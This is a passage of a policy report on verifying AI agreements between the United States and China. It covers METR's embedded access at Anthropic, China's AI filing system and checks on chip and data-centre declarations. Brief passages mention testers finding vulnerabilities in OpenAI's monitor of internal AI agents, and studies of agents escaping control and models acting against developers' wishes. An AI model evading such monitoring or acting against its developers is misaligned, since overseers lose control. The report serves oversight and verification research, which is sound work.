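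The Hercules precedent shows that the United States can let a rival permanently monitor a private factory when it wants something enough in return. It is less helpful as a model for AI inspections. Inspectors at a factory gate can catch a missile stage because it is several metres long and has to leave by road or rail, but a developer can send a trained model out through a cable or use it without moving it. Hercules also depended on Pentagon orders, so it could hardly refuse. AI companies have many other customers, so a president might need a new law to make them accept similar monitoring.

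### What AI companies would fear to expose

Model weights are the most obvious secret, because a thief could run the model without paying for the research and computing behind it, and could remove its safeguards.

Training methods are harder to protect from visitors, who can remember what they learn without carrying anything a search would find. An engineer who learns which of several approaches worked can save a competitor months of failed experiments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. This complicates verification, because compute figures are also what a state would most likely have to declare.

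Customers' data would also be at risk. A data centre's records can contain the documents, computer code and questions that customers submitted, and some customers are government agencies. An inspector might have to look closely at this material to tell whether a group of chips was training a new model or answering customers.

Companies also keep quiet about models they have not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a company can use a new model internally to help build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. A rival that learned how good the new model was would know how far behind it stood. But an agreement that covered only released models would miss the ones that matter most, so inspectors would need at least some information about unreleased models.

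### What companies already show at home

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that give US government testers, now at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The testers can learn a great deal by giving a model difficult tasks, without holding its weights. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary, according to Anthropic's update.

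California went further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train models above a set amount of compute, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks;
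- publish a report when they release a new frontier model;
- report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days;
- send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally.

The last duty gives California's officials a little information about unreleased models. But companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or national security, if they describe what they removed and keep the uncensored version for five years. They must disclose the extent to which they use outside assessors, but they don't have to use any.

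GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) assesses California's law a year after it passed. It describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. GovAI finds that California still needs to improve how it evaluates companies' reports and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. Even an American state with jurisdiction over the companies has so far received mostly documents that the companies wrote themselves.

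The evaluators Amodei promised in September to embed at Anthropic come closer to being inspectors. They were to have "employee-like" access, and he compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wanted them to check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Leicht and Singer say such evaluators would see internal models, logs and communications, and also warn that the science of verification is young.

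On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to the article's headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

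OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spend three weeks there testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

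METR, which took no payment, had already been working inside Anthropic since August on a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks on it and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave them measurements from several stages of training, the amount of compute each stage used, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's own list in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

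METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. METR disclosed that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

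Some limits applied to METR itself as well as its readers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a problem that an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have.

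The access was still valuable. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. In an unpublished version, according to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which could read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have struggled to establish this.

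A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

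### From a friendly evaluator to a Chinese inspector

Anthropic showed METR a great deal but restricted what METR could pass on. A Chinese inspector would have to report findings at least to Beijing, and Chinese AI developers, who are among the competitors Anthropic does not want to help, might then learn of them. The redacted material is therefore a good first guess at what an American company would refuse to show a Chinese inspector. The guess is stronger because a committee of an allied parliament was also refused this material.

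But no law compelled the company to make these choices. A treaty could require companies to show more, as the missile treaty did at Magna. Sharing information with a small group of inspectors bound to secrecy would also expose less than a public report, which Anthropic's American competitors can read.

What a company holds back also depends on what reviewers ask. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic was progressing and why, which touches many of the company's most valuable secrets. Earlier in 2026, METR had studied a different risk, that of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that it noted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua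 and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's account of the risk that its models might act against their users' or developers' wishes. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, although it had the right to veto it entirely, but the reviewers had seen only the internal risk report.

To check compliance with a treaty that required notice of very large training runs, inspectors would mainly need figures for the compute each run used. They would not need to know why one training method worked better than another, just as the inspectors at Magna did not need to know how Hercules made its motors. White's letter mentions that Amodei now favours a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. To check that limit, however, inspectors would have to ask much the same question as METR, and they would need much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

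Even a narrow question can meet resistance. The check that Anthropic dropped concerned only how it divided its compute, which a treaty might well cover. Chinese officials also have little reason to take the word of METR, an American nonprofit, about an American company. Readers who trust METR can learn something from its conclusion without seeing the evidence, but Chinese officials would want a measurement that their own experts could check.

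## Could China's algorithm registry and model filings serve as international declarations?

Chinese companies that offer AI to the public already have to disclose more to their government than American companies do to theirs. Before launching a chatbot to the public in China, a company must give officials a safety assessment, a description of the training data and test accounts, and officials can delay the launch until they are satisfied. If the two states agreed to exchange declarations, Beijing could draw on these records without admitting foreign inspectors. The records would provide a fairly good list of the AI services that Chinese companies offer at home. They would be much less useful for verifying a rule on frontier training, because officials designed them to control what chatbots tell the public, and companies do not have to file models that they do not release.

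### The algorithm registry and the model filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs two systems that outsiders often confuse. In both, providers submit an algorithm or a generative AI service to the authorities through a procedure called filing (bei'an).

The algorithm registry dates from March 2022 and at first covered recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which video or product a user sees next. Providers must file within 10 working days of starting a service, so they can launch before filing. Later that year the government extended the registry to "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, gives the example of Baidu, which filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses. Bit Wise,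 a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers about the filings between April and June 2024.

The model filings began under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in July 2023. The text of the measures added little, requiring providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. But officials built a second, much stricter procedure alongside the registry. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. The lawyers described algorithm filing as largely a formality, while model filing could involve several rounds of testing. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes a "dual filing" requirement, with algorithms going to the central regulator and generative AI services to its provincial offices.

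A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed needs only a lighter registration (dengji) with the local office.

### One chatbot's route to approval

A company in China that wants to open a chatbot to the public has to file because the chatbot could influence public opinion, regardless of the model's capability. The law firm Covington (2023) explains that the Interim Measures do not define high-risk systems. They require filing for services with "the attributes of public opinion or the capacity for social mobilization", which officials seem to interpret broadly.

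The company starts with the algorithm registry, according to Guangzhou's official filing guide. It proves its identity on the regulator's website, then uploads a signed undertaking, a description of how it manages algorithm security, a security self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Outsiders cannot read the self-assessment. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) studied the registry in its first year but could not tell exactly what the assessment had to contain or how the regulator defined security.

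The model filing takes more work. The company gets a form from the provincial office, tests its model and returns the form with these documents:

- a safety assessment;
- the user agreement and privacy policy;
- the rules its workers followed when labelling training data;
- its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

The company also sets up two kinds of test account for officials, one with its extra content filters switched on and one with them off, so officials can see what the model produces without them. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If satisfied, it passes the case to the central regulator, which reviews the documents again, makes its own technical assessment and issues a filing number. Otherwise, the company changes its documents or its model and tries again.

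The company's own tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The "T" marks a recommended standard rather than a compulsory one, but its drafters wrote it to support the filings. It names 31 risks that a model's answers must avoid, and its reference methods set these minimum figures:

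| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

People check one sample of 1,000 answers, and the company checks another with keywords or a classification model. At least 90 per cent of the answers in each sample must pass. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by having it refuse every sensitive subject.

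Rules also apply to training data. For each medium, such as text or images, the company must check at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. It may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

How the regulators do their own testing is less clear. Some lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise said the Cyberspace Administration had outsourced it to other agencies, and all the interviewees expected content to be the main concern. Scholars disagree about whether the procedure amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews and the Guangzhou guide both fit Sheehan's account better. The power to withhold acceptance would help a system of declarations,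 because a regulator that can delay a product launch is well placed to demand complete answers.

The public sees very little of these filings. Alibaba's notice for its Qwen app describes in general terms how the algorithm turns a request into an answer. It lists two filed models, the companies that filed them, and the app's registration number and date. A third company registered the app. The notice does not mention chips, data centres or which version of each model the app runs.

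### How the lists have grown

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. Bit Wise and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 190 filed services in August 2024 and 748 at the end of 2025. Companies therefore filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

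The system now covers AI that runs directly on phones. In July 2026 the regulator listed seven such services, including Apple Intelligence, according to a NetEase report. Three months later, Apple's Tim Cook announced in Shanghai that the service had been approved for China, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). So at least one large American company has gone through a Chinese filing.

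Analysts outside China already use the lists. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* used them to argue that the Chinese industry is less united under central direction than talk of an AI race implies. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* put all the algorithm records into one spreadsheet and said that nobody has a comparable list for the United States.

The 1,245 filed services are not 1,245 frontier models, or even 1,245 different models. The lists also contain little information about how the models change. In September and October the regulator added 133 services and announced a change to just one existing entry. Developers update their models far more often, so most updates probably never appear in the published record. Under the national standard, companies should do a new safety assessment after an important update, but they can do it in-house.

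### Filings compared with declarations

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists things states might verify, including the number of AI chips in use, their location, the data and training practices behind a model, and whether developers follow their declared safety procedures. Developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing power would check that they had done so. The table compares a declaration of this kind with the Chinese filings.

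| Subject | What a declaration would need | What Chinese filings contain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model, and its owner | The company that filed, which may be one of several behind a product |
| Model | Name, version and any earlier model it was built on | Name, workings and training data, but the published name may not identify the version |
| Compute | Operations used in training, and the type and number of chips | Not among the items in the Guangzhou guide |
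| Site | The data centres used for training | Not among the items in the Guangzhou guide |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Results of tests for serious help with weapons, hacking or escape from human control | Results of tests for 31 risks, nearly all about unacceptable content |
| Internal use | Models that the developer uses but has not released | Nothing, unless the company also offers the model to the public |

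The filings cover the developer well and the model fairly well. For the other four subjects, they either lack the information a treaty would need or do not clearly contain it.

### Testing what a chatbot says

The 31 risks begin with incitement to subvert state power and include discrimination, copyright infringement, damage to people's reputations and, for services such as medical advice, inaccurate answers. The list also covers terrorism and anything else that Chinese law prohibits, so a company could include questions about making weapons. But the standard does not require testing how much a model could help a skilled attacker or whether it could copy itself to another computer. A highly dangerous model would pass if it reliably refused to answer, even though someone with the weights might remove its safeguards.

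The pass marks are also too lenient for this purpose. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable when the answers are rude or biased, but not if even one is a working recipe for a pathogen.

Both governments have reasons to keep these results out of an exchange. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with 200 or more for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values". Beijing is unlikely to hand this material to Washington. If Washington accepted a pass under the standard as evidence of safety, it would also be endorsing a test of political speech.

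### Models that nobody has to file

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public. A company or military laboratory can therefore train a model and use it to write code or design its successor without filing it. Bit Wise suggests that some companies might launch abroad first while waiting for approval at home.

The published lists do not show how many models fall outside the system. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed a filing. The rest had not necessarily broken a rule or failed a test. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. The regulator does not publish unsuccessful applications, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing model is unfinished, under review or in private use.

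Timing is another difficulty. A company can apply for a model filing after it has finished training, perhaps months later. If the two states had promised to notify each other before very large training runs, a declaration based on these filings would arrive too late.

The filings also do not separate large models from small ones. California's SB 53 uses a developer's compute as its starting criterion, but China's filing requirement applies equally to a frontier chatbot and a modest one that answers questions about local museums. This may change. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator could not keep up with the number of filings and was considering a stricter procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. That August the regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised better standards for "classification and grading". If officials defined the top grade by compute or dangerous abilities,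 they would have the start of a list of models for a treaty.

### Chips and data centres

The Guangzhou guide does not reproduce the form that providers fill out for a model filing, so the form may include questions the guide leaves out. Two other Chinese documents suggest that questions about computing would not be hard to add.

In May 2026 Peking University asked staff registering large-model projects to report the number and maker of the chips they had trained on. Staff who used an outside cloud company also had to name it and say whether it was foreign, private or state-owned and which province its servers were in. The registration form covers projects still in development and models that only the researchers use. It is an internal university form, not the regulator's, but it includes most of what the public filings leave out.

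Shanghai collects similar details from companies that apply for subsidies to rent computing power for building models, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). On the commission's application template, companies list the model of chip, how many they used, the size of the AI model, the amount of training data, and when each run started and ended. The scheme covers only applicants in Shanghai who rent from unrelated suppliers. Applicants may also be tempted to overstate their computing, while a state that had accepted a limit would be tempted to understate it. An official who held both the subsidy application and the state's declaration could compare them.

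The rules have not been moving in this direction, though. The February 2024 version of the safety requirements included a clause on the supply-chain security of a model's hardware, according to CSET's translation. The 2025 standard covers software, code and backdoors but has no equivalent clause on chips.

### Whether Washington could believe the filings

Chinese officials check part of what companies tell them. They have test accounts, so a company would struggle to pass off a harmless model as its public chatbot. Lying to the Cyberspace Administration would also put a company's business in China at risk. But these checks concern the chatbot's behaviour, and there is no sign that officials visit data centres to count chips or examine training records as part of a filing.

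The quality of checks probably varies too. Bit Wise reports conflicting accounts of whether provincial offices tested models themselves or just forwarded the documents. The Guangzhou guide says that both levels test models, but some provinces may work differently. CSET's editors say that fierce competition and rapid model releases make it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures.

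Even if every company told Beijing the truth, Washington would receive only what Beijing chose to pass on. American analysts could compare the entries with the public lists and with the apps, since providers must display the name and number of the model they use. This could reveal a public service missing from a declaration, but it would not reveal a secret model. The UN board says more generally that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

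### What Beijing and Washington would gain

The first purpose of a declaration is to put a state on record, so that others have something definite to check and a false entry becomes a violation. The declaration itself does not have to be proof. Domestic filings could serve this purpose sooner than a completely new system, because Chinese companies already have to file, provincial officials know how to process the documents, and the Cyberspace Administration could act as the national contact point. China already compiles declarations this way for its chemical plants.

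The approach would also help answer a political objection. Cai Cuihong, who helps direct a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, argued in May 2026 that cooperation must be reciprocal. Cai said China would not accept being folded into "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A declaration that began with Chinese forms and filing numbers would be harder to portray as such a framework. The same newsletter quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and favours narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and talks on terminology. Comparing each side's forms would be a good first step in the talks on terminology.

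The Cyberspace Administration could collect and forward declarations, but its expertise is in online content, so specialists from elsewhere would probably have to judge answers about biological weapons or a runaway agent. Asia Society has pointed out that no Chinese body has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

### A minimal extract

The two states would not need to exchange whole filings. For each model above an agreed size, a short extract could contain:

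1. the company that trained the model and the group that owns it;
2. the model's name and version, its Chinese filing number if it has one, and any earlier model it was built on;
3. a range for the training compute, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations or above 10²⁶;
4. the province or American state where the training took place, and the company that supplied the computing;
5. the date of any tests for an agreed list of dangerous abilities, and who ran them;
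6. whether the developer uses the model internally, and since when.

Chinese officials could take most of the company and model details from existing records. They would need to ask extra questions about compute and location, like those Peking University asks. Reporting test dates and internal use would require a new legal duty, because this information would have to cover models that companies do not offer to the public.

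An official could work out the compute range from the kind of figures Shanghai collects. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the official would count only the ones used. A model that uses all of its 200 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company reported using 20,000 chips equivalent to the H100, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run should have lasted about 35 days. A reported run of 100 days would suggest that the company used its chips very inefficiently, made a mistake or left something out.

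The extract would omit the weights, training data, user records, keywords and test questions. It would also omit the exact number of chips and the length of the training run, because a competitor could use them to estimate how efficiently the company trains.

### What the United States could offer in return

The United States would have trouble producing the same extract, because it has no national filing system. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could be the American contact point, but it depends on developers giving it access voluntarily. Companies' reports under California's SB 53 would supply only some of the details. Congress would probably have to pass a law to make every frontier developer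 answer all six questions.

Until then, Washington could offer a voluntary version for the few companies that train the largest American models. It could also share methods for testing models for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, which would fill the largest gap in the Chinese standard. Sharing them would fit the exchange on testing that Bessent predicted before the Shenzhen meeting.

China would still risk more by answering the question about compute, because the answers, like a count of its chips, could help Washington tighten its export controls. A broad range would reveal less than an exact figure, but an entry above 10²⁶ operations might still prompt an investigation into how a company got its chips. Washington could promise not to use declarations to enforce the controls, but Beijing would have no good way to check compliance.

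## How could declarations of chips and computing be checked from outside?

Neither China's filings nor California's law gives officials a full list of the computers that train frontier models. A declaration of computing would provide one. Each state would report its AI chips by type and number, with a total in H100-equivalents. It would also list its data centres above an agreed size, with the location, operator and power supply of each, and its training runs above an agreed number of operations. The United States and China have not agreed to exchange any of this information. Outside analysts already do some of the checks described here, and researchers have proposed the others.

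Outsiders could catch some false entries by comparing the number of chips declared at a site with its power supply. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW), according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, so a declaration of 50,000 at a site with a 20 MW supply would be suspect because they would need about 50 MW.

But a declaration can be consistent and still false if the state leaves a site out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate two tasks: checking that declared computing is used as its owner claims, and checking that no computing is undeclared. Outside observers can help mainly with the second. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find that a state working alone can learn in broad terms how a rival is investing in computing and power, but cannot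 reliably learn what the computers are calculating.

### Following the chips

American analysts could begin by estimating how many chips China should have. They would take its stock on an agreed date, add the chips Chinese factories had since made and those China had imported, and subtract exports and scrapped chips. If China declared far fewer than this estimate, some would be unaccounted for. Chinese analysts could do the same for the United States.

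Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten name the main ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce all the fast memory that sits beside those processors. Most of these companies are based outside the United States and China, so their records would give China some evidence about American chips that did not come from the US government.

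The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to count the world's chips from public information. Of 20.2 million chips, it traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

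A million chips is a very loose limit, since 100,000 are enough for a large frontier training run. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide. Governments could also trace more chips than Epoch, because they can demand unpublished invoices and customs records. Even so, a 1 per cent error in a count of 20 million is 200,000 chips, twice as many as such a training run needs.

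China's official statistics can be compared with outside estimates. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites official data showing that China had reached 788 exaflops of AI computing by June 2025. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so this is equivalent to roughly 790,000 H100s. The market-research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year, or just over a million H100s, which is close to Epoch's 1.12 million. The match may be partly luck, because the figures are for different dates. Tao also cites an Epoch estimate that China had about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing, whereas 1.12 million H100s would be less than 6 per cent of the world total of 20.2 million. Estimates that differ this much cannot settle a dispute over a treaty, and a national total does not show where particular chips are.

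### What satellites show

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts look for a very large flat-roofed building, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big circular fans. A building of the same size with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. Images at 50 centimetres per pixel are sharp enough for most of this work, and companies sell them from about $15 a square kilometre. Neither government would have to rely on its secret satellites, and a third country could check the same images.

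The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with company announcements and found inconsistencies. The same method could catch a state that declared a data centre unfinished when its cooling towers were already in place.

Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, but Epoch's researchers cautioned in TechSpot that the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. Converting power to computing adds more error because images don't show the chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of power for AI computing. That would supply about 286,000 H100s, but Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity, and Cottier and Bye needed Huawei's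 documents as well as satellite images to judge what was probably inside. They put the campus at roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. A declaration of chips by type would remove much of this guesswork, and the power estimate would limit how far the declaration could be from the truth.

Small data centres are harder to find by satellite. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these need large water-cooled plants that are unusual for a building of their size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look more like those of other buildings, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. There are also more small sites to search. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325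 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Infrared images can help because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a warm cooling plant suggests that the computers it serves are running. But the images don't indicate what the computers are doing, and an operator who wanted to hide the activity could spread the heat out or release it into water.

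### Electricity, paperwork and informants

A power company would notice a data centre that draws 10 MW day and night. One with 100 H100-equivalents would be hard to pick out, because it draws about as much as a medium-sized commercial customer, and the United States alone has millions of those. Unlike satellite images, electricity records also require the cooperation of the utilities, and a state that was cheating could tell its utilities to falsify them.

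Scher and other researchers (2025) would still use these records in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that electricity data is easier to share because it is less sensitive than other intelligence. They also suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enormous amounts of power and could conceal a data centre. Checking the records from outside would then lead to requests for access to sites.

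Building permits, job advertisements and supplier contracts can fill in details that images miss. Epoch AI reports that its analysts read that some Amazon data centres were in Madison County, Mississippi, and found them by looking for large areas of cleared land and buildings of a familiar design. Erwin (2025) reports in *New report details China's push to dominate artificial intelligence* that the intelligence firm Strider Technologies and a Washington research group counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced. Such a list is a useful starting point, though an announced data centre may never open.

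Secret projects leave fewer records, so finding them depends more on intelligence. A large site needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it, and spies may intercept orders for equipment. Baker and colleagues treat intelligence, whistleblowers and staff interviews as separate layers of verification and satellite images as a supplement to them. But intelligence can be wrong, as it was about the Yinhe.

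### Chips that are hard to count

Suppose a distributor in Singapore buys 8,000 Nvidia chips and secretly ships them to Shenzhen. Nvidia's records still list them in Singapore. If only the United States and China declared their chips, Washington would have no reason to look for the missing ones. If Singapore also declared its chips, its total would be 8,000 short of Nvidia's records. Smuggling is therefore easier to detect when more countries make declarations, or when chips can report their own location. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026), the technology commentator Michael Parekh describes smuggled Nvidia chips as one of three American sources that have kept Chinese developers close to the frontier, along with rented computing and the outputs of American models. He adds that Washington and the American AI companies acted against all three in November.

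Chinese-made chips raise a different problem, because American officials cannot read Huawei's sales records. They would have to estimate production from the size of the factories, the machines inside them and the supply of memory. The possible error is limited for now, because Huawei's total output of computing is only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). If Washington estimated 4 per cent and the true figure were twice that, the missing chips would equal another 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, which could still fill several large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible because it would be too large and complex, although this could change if less advanced chips became sufficient.

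Rented computing may be the largest of these gaps. In October, ServerNews (2026) reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026 and were expected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the restrictions of 16 November. The 2026 figure is nearly as large as the number of chips Epoch attributed to China. A list of data centres on Chinese soil would miss all this rented computing, and a list of everything Chinese companies used would count it twice if the host country also declared it. The simplest remedy would be for the company that owns the chips to declare them and name its largest customers. Most of these chips are American, so Washington may find it easier to track them than those in China. Beijing would have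 more trouble finding out whether an American company had rented a cluster in a country friendly to Washington.

Declarations are hardest to check from outside when a state spreads its chips over many small sites and links them by cable. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that the losses will become minimal. A treaty might then have to cover small data centres too.

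A state could also build one large site where cameras cannot see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an undersea training site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need so much manual repair. Observers would have the best chance of detecting such a site during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. According to the same study, a disused mine would be far easier to maintain, and builders could pass off the digging as ordinary construction. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding its work.

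### The history of the 10²⁶ threshold

President Biden's 2023 reporting order resembled part of such a declaration. Besides the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it set a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a cluster theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, also had to report its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to require quarterly reports, but it had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order.

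The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers. It counts the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but does not require companies to report their data centres or chips. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission.

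When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers and help richer ones. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

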